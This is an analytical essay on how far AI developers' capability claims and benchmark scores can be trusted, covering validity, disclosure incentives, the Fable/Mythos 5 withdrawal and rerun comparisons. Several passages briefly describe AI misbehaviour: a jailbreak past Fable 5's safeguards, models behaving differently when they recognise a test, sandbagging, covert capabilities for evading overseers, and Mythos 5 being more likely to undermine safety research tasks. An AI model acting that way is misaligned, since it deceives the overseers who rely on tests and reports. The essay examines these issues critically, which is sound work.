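# How far AI developers' capability claims and benchmark scores can be trusted

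## What do AI developers claim, and what would it take to check a claim?

A capability claim is an AI developer's statement about what its model can or cannot do. Most of the models are large language models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train on vast amounts of text. These models now also write software, operate computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Customers use capability claims to choose products, and the companies use them to decide whether a model is safe to sell. The company making the claim has usually run most of the tests behind it.

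### How claims reach the public

Most people encounter capability claims in launch posts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one model under two names: Fable, for everyone, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos, for approved organizations, with looser safeguards. According to the post, the model had answered two open questions about black holes, produced original designs for three working electronic devices, and converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours of work. Such a result shows that a model did something at least once, but not how often it fails or how much the engineers helped.

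Launch posts also carry tables of benchmark scores, which usually set the new model beside its rivals. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers often take the rivals' scores from other sources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, says that figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies' own reports or from public leaderboards. Two scores in the same row may therefore reflect different harnesses or different elicitation. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which sets its tools, memory and instructions. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget.

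A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's card for 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, and the company ran most of the evaluations itself. Developers sometimes release a model before its card. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had still not published a card for its latest Gemini model, although the company had promised at a summit in Seoul a year earlier to disclose what its models can and cannot do. Developers also revise cards after launch. OpenAI amended its GPT-6 Astra card twice in late September 2026, once to add results on updated versions of some tests. Anyone who checks a claim therefore needs to know which edition of the card it comes from.

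The most serious claims in these documents concern dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could help cause large-scale harm, such as developing cyberattacks or biological weapons. Each developer sets its own capability thresholds for them, which are the levels at which it has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. OpenAI (2026) presented Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a model as Critical in this area if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

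Other threshold statements are less clear. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon. It found it hard to say confidently whether the model had crossed a lower threshold, significant help to people with basic technical training, and treated the model as if it had. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents and finds the same approach in the card for the older Claude Opus 4: Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, and applied the stronger protections anyway. "Cannot rule out" can lead to the same safeguards as "crossed", but it describes the state of the evidence rather than the model, a difference that is easily lost in news reports.

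### Who can run the tests

Before release, the developer holds the only copies of the model, so third-party evaluators, which neither build nor sell the model, can test it only by invitation. For Mythos 5.1, the nonprofit METR (2026) had ten business days of access, Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one staff interview. A developer may also not invite an evaluator. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that, for the first time, the British government's AI Security Institute did not take part in Anthropic's pre-release testing of a model.

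After release, anyone with an account can test a model, but only the public version. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), yet *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards had lowered its score on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If an outsider tested Fable and got a lower score than Anthropic reported for Mythos, that would not show that Anthropic had exaggerated.

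Outsiders can also examine a developer's reasoning without running the model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage, based on drafts that the company shared.

### Four questions

Every capability claim that rests on a test raises four questions:

1. Did the model get this score?
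2. Does the score measure the ability named?
3. Does the ability show in ordinary use?
4. Does it amount to the danger, or the safety, that the developer claims?

People often confuse these questions, but a "yes" to one does not imply a "yes" to the next. Who should answer them is a separate policy question. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, argues that developers who release AI systems should have to prove that the systems perform as claimed, and keep proving it for as long as the systems are in use.

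Whether a score demonstrates an ability is a question of validity, a concept from psychological and educational testing that means the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it. The most usable version for AI is a guide from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) sets out three steps. The first is to decide whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic (a "criterion"), or something abstract, such as intelligence (a "construct"). The second is to state the claim in full. The third is to ask whether the evidence supports that claim or only a narrower, related one.

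The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the guide, gives the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That result is reasonable evidence that the model can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence of human-level reasoning, which also includes common sense and adaptability. It therefore makes little sense to call a benchmark valid or invalid without specifying the claim it is meant to support.

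The guide breaks validity into five types. A test has content validity if it covers all the relevant cases, and criterion validity if its results agree with an already validated standard. It has construct validity if it measures the intended ability and not something else, such as skill at taking tests. It has external validity if its results hold in other settings. Consequential validity concerns the real-world effects of how people interpret and use the results.

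Salaudeen and colleagues try this on GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score 65%. A high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer specialized multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To support the broader claim that it can answer specialized science questions in general, a developer would need to test more fields, such as medicine and engineering, and include open-ended questions. A high score gives very little support to the claim that the model has general graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues call their grading of these claims subjective, and another reader might change a grade or two, but the order of the three claims is hard to dispute.

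The guide concentrates on the middle of the chain. It takes the reported score as given and leaves aside claims about risk, although it presents its method as applicable to them. Readers need other sources to judge whether the score is right and whether the model is dangerous.

### One score, followed to the end

Suppose a company tests a new model on 500 coding tasks. Each task has a software project with a fault and a written description of the fault. The model edits the code, and automatic checks test whether the repair works. The model passes 400 tasks, and the company announces a score of 80% and says that the model "does the work of an engineer". This example is invented, but a similar claim appears in TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, which took its headline from a remark about Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

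To confirm the 80%, an outsider needs the exact version of the model, the tasks, the harness, the computing budget and preferably the model's 500 answers. The number of attempts matters a great deal. If the company counted a task as solved when any of five tries succeeded, a model that solves only 27.5% of tasks at the first try could reach the same figure, since 1 − (1 − 0.275)⁵ ≈ 0.80. (This is the extreme case, with all tasks equally hard and each try independent of the others. With real tasks the gap would be smaller.)

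Chance also affects the score. If the 500 tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of an 80% score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. A rival that scores 78% may be just as good, and it would take a task-by-task comparison of the two models to tell. Statistical guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from "generalized accuracy" on the wider set of questions they represent. The field has not settled these basics. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published when the agency released draft guidance on running benchmarks, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

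Even if the score holds up, "the work of an engineer" is a construct, and the test measured a criterion, which was repairing faults that somebody else had already found and described. Engineers also decide what to build, question bad requests, review colleagues' code and keep old systems running. To connect the score to the claim, the company would need a survey of what engineers do and a test that samples from those tasks. It would also need a check that the automatic grading rejects bad repairs and accepts good ones, evidence that the test tasks and their answers were not in the model's training data, and results from human engineers on the same tasks. Without these, the company could claim only that the model can usually repair a well-described fault when automatic checks exist.

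Even if the company builds a far better test that covers the whole job, and the model scores 80% on that too, the model can still disappoint in ordinary use. Real requests are vague, the code is private and full of local conventions, and somebody has to check the result. If a project takes ten steps and the model has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, it has about an 11% chance of finishing without an error (0.8¹⁰). An engineer who cannot tell which fifth of the work is wrong has to read all of it. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton on the agency's draft, argues that accuracy is necessary but insufficient and that evaluators should treat reliability as a goal in its own right. The best evidence would be a trial that randomly assigns real jobs to engineers with and without the model, then counts the hours spent, the changes that the project's owners accept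 and the faults that turn up months later.

A model that passes such a trial is not necessarily dangerous. Repairing described faults in ordinary software falls far short of OpenAI's Critical level, which involves exploiting unknown flaws in hardened targets. If the company also warned that its model threatens computer security, supporting that claim would require attempts to break into well-defended systems in a controlled setting, comparisons of attackers who have the model with attackers who have only the usual tools, and tests of the safeguards on the public version.

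Someone must then decide whether the results reach the threshold, which is seldom sharply defined. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews system cards at length, describes Anthropic's threshold decisions as "ultimately a function of vibes", though he grants that most of them turn out well. One disputed case involves a nearly numerical criterion. In September, Anthropic gave two reasons why Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, one of which was that it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress attributable to AI. In November, Mowshowitz reports, METR put the speed-up of AI research inside the company at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. He rejects Anthropic's finding that the newer Mythos 5.2 stays below the threshold.

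Disproving one claim in the chain removes support for the next, but doesn't show that the next is false. If the 80% figure is wrong, for example, the model may still do an engineer's work, and a good trial in a real company could show this without any benchmark.

### Errors in both directions

The invented company overstated its model, but understating one is just as possible, and with dangerous capabilities it is the worse mistake. A model can score low because the harness was poorly built, the testers gave it too little time, or it refused to answer. Anthropic met refusals in its biology tests of Mythos 5.1, so it took several of the scores from an earlier version that had not been trained to decline harmful requests. In the card for its older model o1, as Samadi notes, OpenAI tells readers to treat the results as a lower bound, since better prompting or longer runs might bring out more.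 A test can also be too easy to find a model's limit. In June 2026 METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do.

Success on a test is stronger evidence of what a model can do than failure is of what it can't. A model that builds a working attack under fair conditions is capable of building one, but a failed attempt shows only that it failed that time, with those tools and that budget. Claims of safety often rest on such failures, so they are harder to check than claims of danger, which can rest on successes.

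Many safety claims are also capability claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody gave them. The first claim in that argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them act without their overseers noticing. The first limitation the report lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

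Other safety claims are about what a model does rather than what it could do, such as OpenAI's claim that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to challenging requests. These claims raise the same four questions, and the one about ordinary use is especially hard to answer because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked such recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic published the figure, but cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behavior.

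## Why might a developer overstate what its model can do?

Some errors in capability claims come from testing mistakes, such as a badly built harness, and others come from the developer's interests. The company that describes a model also sells it, uses it to raise money and must follow any rules governments make for it. Most of these interests favor stronger claims, although American developers have had good reason since June 2026 to make weaker ones.

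### Customers, investors, recruits and regulators

The most obvious motive is sales. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat model releases and their documentation as advertising, because each release represents billions of dollars already spent and billions more that investors might add. But a company that can try a model on its own work for a few dollars soon learns whether the launch post was right, so developers gain more from exaggerating to people who can't check.

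Investors are closer to that position, since they pay for what a company will be able to sell in several years. The valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their most advanced models, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). Anthropic has also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that when Anthropic held back its Mythos model in the spring of 2026, OpenAI told investors that the real reason was a shortage of computing power. These facts establish a strong motive to overstate, but they don't show that anyone inflated a particular score.

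The idea that developers overstate their models' abilities in order to attract recruits is mostly inference. Researchers like to work on the best models, and companies compete fiercely to hire them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. But candidates for such jobs have friends inside the companies and are probably the audience least likely to rely on a launch post.

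The regulatory motive is the most disputed. A developer that convinces lawmakers its technology is dangerous may get rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, a form of regulatory capture. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", has repeatedly accused Anthropic of this. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, attributes some of the alarm about Mythos to a deliberate publicity campaign with that aim, but offers no evidence of such a campaign. Anthropic does openly ask for regulation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that government should have the power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. The proposal is consistent with both sincere worry and a commercial plan, because such a power would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic,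 but compliance costs would burden small firms more.

### Danger as advertising

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs on a given subject, and declined to release the full version because people might use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released successively larger versions over the year and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics called the episode a publicity stunt, but OpenAI had described it as an experiment in responsible publication, meant to establish habits before more dangerous models arrived.

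In April 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos was too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected partners. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, accused the company of "fear-based marketing" and suggested that the hype served to keep advanced AI in a few hands, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. OpenAI had itself held back GPT-2 in 2019. *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist with no model to sell, describes a seven-year routine of "scare, hype, release" and points out that Amodei and two other Anthropic leaders helped write the GPT-2 announcement. But the same people would also have repeated their warnings if they had sincerely worried about misuse since 2019.

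Marcus had been milder in April, when he credited Anthropic with admirable restraint in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* and passed on a friend's remark that outsiders cannot tell real concern from fear used as marketing. Newport draws a harsher conclusion from the same difficulty in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* and would almost entirely discount companies' claims until somebody independent verifies them.

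Defenders reply that warning about a product's dangers would be strange marketing. One commenter on *Against credulous AI hype* observes that companies selling to other businesses don't usually tell customers that the product might be extremely dangerous, or publish long documents admitting mistakes that outsiders would struggle to find. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* adds that Anthropic lost money through its strict limits on Fable and invited government scrutiny by flagging what Mythos could do. Both sides may be partly right. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that the way the company justifies its actions feeds the cynics and also gives it its "magic". A warning that attracts customers can still be correct.

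### Does holding a model back prove sincerity?

In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin gave the best-known argument for Anthropic's good faith. He said the company's annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months, and that it was withholding a model that might bring in hundreds of billions because it had decided releasing it wasn't worth the risk. This implies that nobody would give up so much money for a bluff. Two ideas from economics help to test this argument.

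Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 how much an audience can learn from "cheap talk", meaning statements that anyone can make freely and nobody can check. Suppose a model's ability is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. Customers want the true figure, and the developer wants them to believe a figure 10 points too high. Exact numbers are useless, because the developer would add 10, customers would subtract 10, and the developer would add more. Customers can learn only from broad categories. At best, the developer calls models below 30 "modest" and models above 30 "strong", and customers take the words to mean 15 and 65, the middle of each range. A developer whose model is exactly at 30 would like customers to believe 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by using the wrong word. If the developer wants to be overrated by 25 points or more, customers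 can't rely even on these two categories and learn nothing from what it says.

Claims about a model that outsiders can't use are close to cheap talk. But holding the model back requires a sacrifice, and Michael Spence's theory of signaling (1973) explains when a sacrifice makes a claim believable. In his example, a degree can convince employers that a worker is able, even if the courses taught nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to earn. If it were equally hard for everyone, employers couldn't use it to identify able workers.

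Suppose one developer has a strong model that would earn $100 million a month, and another has a weak model that would earn $20 million. Either can hold its model back and call it too dangerous to sell. If the public believes this, the developer gains investment and prestige worth $50 million a month.

| Invented figures, $ million a month | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from being believed | +50 | +50 |
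| Revenue given up | −100 | −20 |
| **Result of holding back** | **−50** | **+30** |
| Harm and liability avoided | +90 | 0 |
| **Result with harm included** | **+40** | **+30** |

Considering revenue alone, only a developer with a weak model profits from withholding it. Withholding a model as a signal of its strength costs an honest developer more than a bluffer, and Spence's theory requires the reverse. An audience that worked this out would assume that a withheld model was weak, and the bluff would stop working. The size of the sacrifice, which Wiblin's argument relies on, therefore cannot establish honesty by itself.

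The result changes if a dangerous model can cost its developer money after release, through lawsuits, emergency repairs or a government order to take it down. Suppose those costs come to $90 million a month for the strong model and nothing for the weak one. Holding back then costs the strong developer only $10 million and the weak one $20 million. With a reward between the two, say $15 million, only the strong developer holds back, so the public can tell which model is strong. With the table's reward of $50 million, both hold back and the public learns nothing. In general, holding back can distinguish the two only if the extra harm avoided (here $90 million) exceeds the extra revenue given up (here $80 million).

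A developer's sacrifice is good evidence that it believes its model is dangerous only if the developer has reason to avoid the harm. It has reason to avoid harming strangers if courts would make it pay for the damage or if its leaders care about it. The audience has to assume that one of these is true before it can infer much from the sacrifice. Even then, the sacrifice is evidence only of what the developer believes, and the developer may have misjudged the danger.

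The real sacrifices are also hard to measure. OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, so it gave up little by withholding GPT-2. If Anthropic lacked the computers to serve Mythos widely, or if, as *Against credulous AI hype* suggests is possible, the model wasn't ready, then Anthropic gave up far less than Wiblin supposed. It also only postponed most of the revenue, since it began selling a public model of the same class in June.

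Later exposure is a better deterrent, because it punishes only developers that bluff. Wiblin makes this point in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* about the hashes Anthropic published in April. A hash is a short code computed from a document, in this case a description of a software flaw that Anthropic was keeping secret until someone could repair it. Once Anthropic reveals a description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the description when it made its claim. A developer that knew of no such flaws would have no descriptions to reveal.

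### What silence about a score means

Developers also choose which results to publish. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that this freedom shouldn't help them, as long as they can prove their results and buyers know they have some. Suppose five developers' models score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on the same test. If none of them publishes, buyers assume each model scores the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 publish. The average of the remaining three is 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The average of the last two is 20, so the developer with 30 also publishes. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and buyers can infer that its score is the lowest.

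The argument fails if readers don't notice that a score is missing. Suppose half of them assume that a silent developer is average, at 50, while the rest assume it scored 20. A developer that actually scored 30 then does better by staying silent, because readers' guesses average 35. People made this kind of mistake in a laboratory experiment that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021. Players with unfavorable information often withheld it, and the players on the other side were not suspicious enough.

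Readers of a launch post are in a worse position than those players, who knew what the other side could have told them. Hundreds of benchmarks exist, and no rule requires developers to report particular ones. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse than its predecessor on MRCR, a test of finding the right passage in a long text full of distractions. The company published the result "for scientific honesty" but said it was phasing the test out because people don't use long texts that way. It may be right, but few readers of a later system card would notice that the test was gone or know that the last published result was bad.

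A developer can also publish a bad result where few will look. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that the card reported declines in safety, but beneath a reassuring headline. In one of these, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Anthropic had also stopped giving certain details about contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. The analysis also credits Anthropic with disclosing more about contamination than OpenAI and Google, whose cards shared many of the other weaknesses. It is therefore hard to know what an omission means, and a developer that reports a problem can look worse than a rival that never mentions it.

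### Reasons to claim less

A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can be a disadvantage for the developer, because crossing a capability threshold requires safeguards that can delay a launch or annoy customers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched with a very broad filter on biology because waiting for a more precise one would have taken weeks or months. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the filter sent one user to a weaker model for asking "What is protein?" For the same launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on safeguards and began keeping customers' data for 30 days, which it says lost it goodwill.

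A developer could avoid such costs by testing lazily, by interpreting a vague threshold generously, or by sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance on a test, either by the model or by the developer that prepares it. Nobody has publicly shown that a developer did this to stay below a threshold, but it would be hard to detect. A company can face pressure both to overstate and to understate, because the two pressures apply to different claims. Sales teams want the model to look excellent at coding, but nobody in the company gains if it looks useful for making pathogens. Both pressures apply to cybersecurity, because the ability to find flaws in software is a selling point and a danger.

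### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government gave AI developers more reason to avoid a reputation for dangerous models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. It had told officials the date several times and they hadn't objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On June 11, Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that his researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. The next day, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department allowed selected organizations to use Mythos again on June 26, and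 the government lifted the controls on June 30.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter to Anthropic that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use its models. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). But an administration official told Axios that the order covered only one company because other models did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set, so the order rested on a belief that Mythos was exceptionally capable.

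The digital-rights group EFF, which opposed the order, says Anthropic contributed to public anxiety by initially calling Mythos too dangerous to release. Sacks used Anthropic's own statements against it. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said the company had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon and then refused to fix a hole in its safeguards.

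Officials had other evidence too. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). A more dramatic story became public on the day of Jassy's call. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an exercise, according to a report in The Economist discussed in *The Once and Future Fable 4*. That account is third-hand, and the blog post warns against getting carried away by it. If either account is accurate, the government did not depend on Anthropic's publicity.

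The immediate trigger was a dispute about safeguards. Anthropic had claimed that Fable's protections were the strongest of any released model, and Amazon's researchers had got past them in at least one way. What they obtained is disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable had identified some software flaws and, in one case, written code to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small, older Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, agreed that the government had overreacted. Even Jassy told the Treasury secretary that the hacking abilities of all the leading models concerned him, not just Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). Sacks answered that a bypass leading to a cyberweapon is serious by definition.

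Anthropic spent June arguing that the ability exposed by the jailbreak was ordinary, while still describing Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. The two claims are compatible, because the second is about the unrestricted model. But a company would also make both claims if it wanted a reputation for capability without the consequences.

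Other causes may have mattered as much. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had gained access. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman adds a rumor about a South Korean telecommunications company and concludes that the decisive cause may never be known. At most, the evidence supports the claim that Mythos's reputation, which Anthropic had helped build, made a narrow jailbreak look like an emergency.

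Other developers could conclude that it is safer to understate what their models can do. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order might discourage companies from being open with the government, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to customers the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Understating may not work for long, however, if the government measures the models itself. An executive order of June 2 tells officials to build a classified test of hacking ability and use it to decide which models count as "covered", according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026).

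### Exaggeration without lying

A motive to exaggerate does not prove deceit, and many overstatements happen without any. Wiblin, a commentator rather than a developer, provides an unusually well-documented example. In April he described Mythos as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew the line and explained how he had reached it. He had reasoned that Mythos seemed able to find serious flaws in every major browser and operating system, that the best state hackers can do the same, and that those hackers can get into almost any ordinary device. Each step sounded reasonable, but finding flaws is different from combining enough of them to break in, and iPhones in particular resist all but the best attackers.

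Details also drop out as people repeat a claim. Wiblin quoted Anthropic's figure that Mythos succeeded in 72% of attempts to attack the Firefox browser, but he left out two details that Anthropic had published. The test version lacked some of Firefox's defenses, and the success rate fell to 4.4% without two particular bugs.

A developer's staff can easily become too optimistic about their model, because they know how to get the best from it and remember its successes. Reporting only the best of several results can also inflate a score, even if every measurement is honest. Suppose a team tests ten versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 80%, on 500 tasks and announces the highest score. Chance alone will make that score nearly three points too high on average. One inflated score is therefore weak evidence of an intent to mislead. A long series of errors that all favor the company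 is evidence of bias, but only internal records could show that someone knowingly made a false claim.

### Legal penalties

In the United States, only some penalties depend on whether a developer was careless or deceitful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a misleading advertisement without proving intent, and it expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before making them. In 2024 DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the product performed like a human lawyer. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general writing.

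False claims about AI can lead to financial penalties or criminal charges. In 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In 2025, federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that the founder raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed the app's purchases, when the true rate of automation was effectively zero.

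These cases concerned products that lacked the advertised ability, or claims with almost no basis. Neither agency appears to have brought a case over a frontier developer's benchmark scores. A benchmark score usually comes from a real test, with the favorable settings described in a footnote, and courts tend to treat a phrase such as "our most capable model" as ordinary sales talk.

Still, the legal risk is growing. A company that sells shares to the public is liable for important misstatements in its registration documents even if it didn't mean to deceive, so Anthropic's planned share sale would increase its legal exposure for careless claims. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for the largest companies.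 The law's wording covers inventing a danger as well as hiding one, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

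## Do models get the scores that developers report?

The most direct way to check a published score is to rerun the test. For a multiple-choice exam, this takes little more than access to the model, and the best comparison so far found no clear case of inflation. Rerunning is much harder when the model works through a long task on its own, because the score depends heavily on the harness, the budget and the number of attempts. A developer can publish a score that is accurate for its own setup while an outsider gets a far lower one from the same model.

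### Repeating a science exam

The research group Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest questions of the GPQA science benchmark, with scores from its own tests. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The models came out between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference | Standard error | p-value |
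|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

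Mistral had not published a GPQA result, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company had endorsed.

Epoch applied a z-test, which divides each difference by its standard error. For GPT-5 this gives 1.2 / 2.2 ≈ 0.55. If only chance separated the two scores, a gap at least that large would occur 59% of the time (p = 0.59). By convention, a difference is significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which requires a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors. None of the eight differences was close to that large. Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare.

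The test could easily have missed moderate inflation, though. A gap was significant only if it reached 3.9 points for Grok 4 (1.96 × 2.0), or 6.3 points for Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. The test would have detected inflation of exactly that size only about half the time, because chance raises Epoch's own measurement as often as it lowers it. An 80% chance of detection would require inflation of 5.6 to 9 points, depending on the model. Smaller differences now decide rankings. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it listed six models with GPQA Diamond scores between 92.6% and 96.0%, so four extra points would have moved the lowest-scoring model to first place.

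Six of the seven developers that published their own score reported a higher number than Epoch got. The average gap for all seven is 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1, so chance could explain it. If developers published their models' answers, comparing them with Epoch's question by question could detect a gap of a point or two. Epoch's standard errors are about as large as you would expect if the 198 questions were a random sample from a bigger pool, but the developers used the same questions, so much of that uncertainty doesn't apply to the comparison.

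Epoch notes that it checked only one benchmark, with one model per developer, and that it would not notice a bias in its own testing. Rerunning a benchmark also doesn't correct its faults, such as wrong answer keys or questions that leaked into the training data. GPQA is among the easiest benchmarks to reproduce, since the model reads a question and picks one of four options. A developer could still raise its score by having the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer, but Epoch found no sign of this.

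A developer that reports an accurate score on one test may still report misleading scores on others. Meta's GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick passed Epoch's check, but in April 2025 the company entered a different version of Maverick, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That version ranked second, while the publicly released version later ranked around 32nd. Meta denied that it had artificially boosted its results, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" them, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

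### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored squares and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by experiment. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the median for people who finished that level. A model that finishes every level in no more actions than that median scores 100%.

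ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter. The foundation ran both tests itself, on the same unpublished games.

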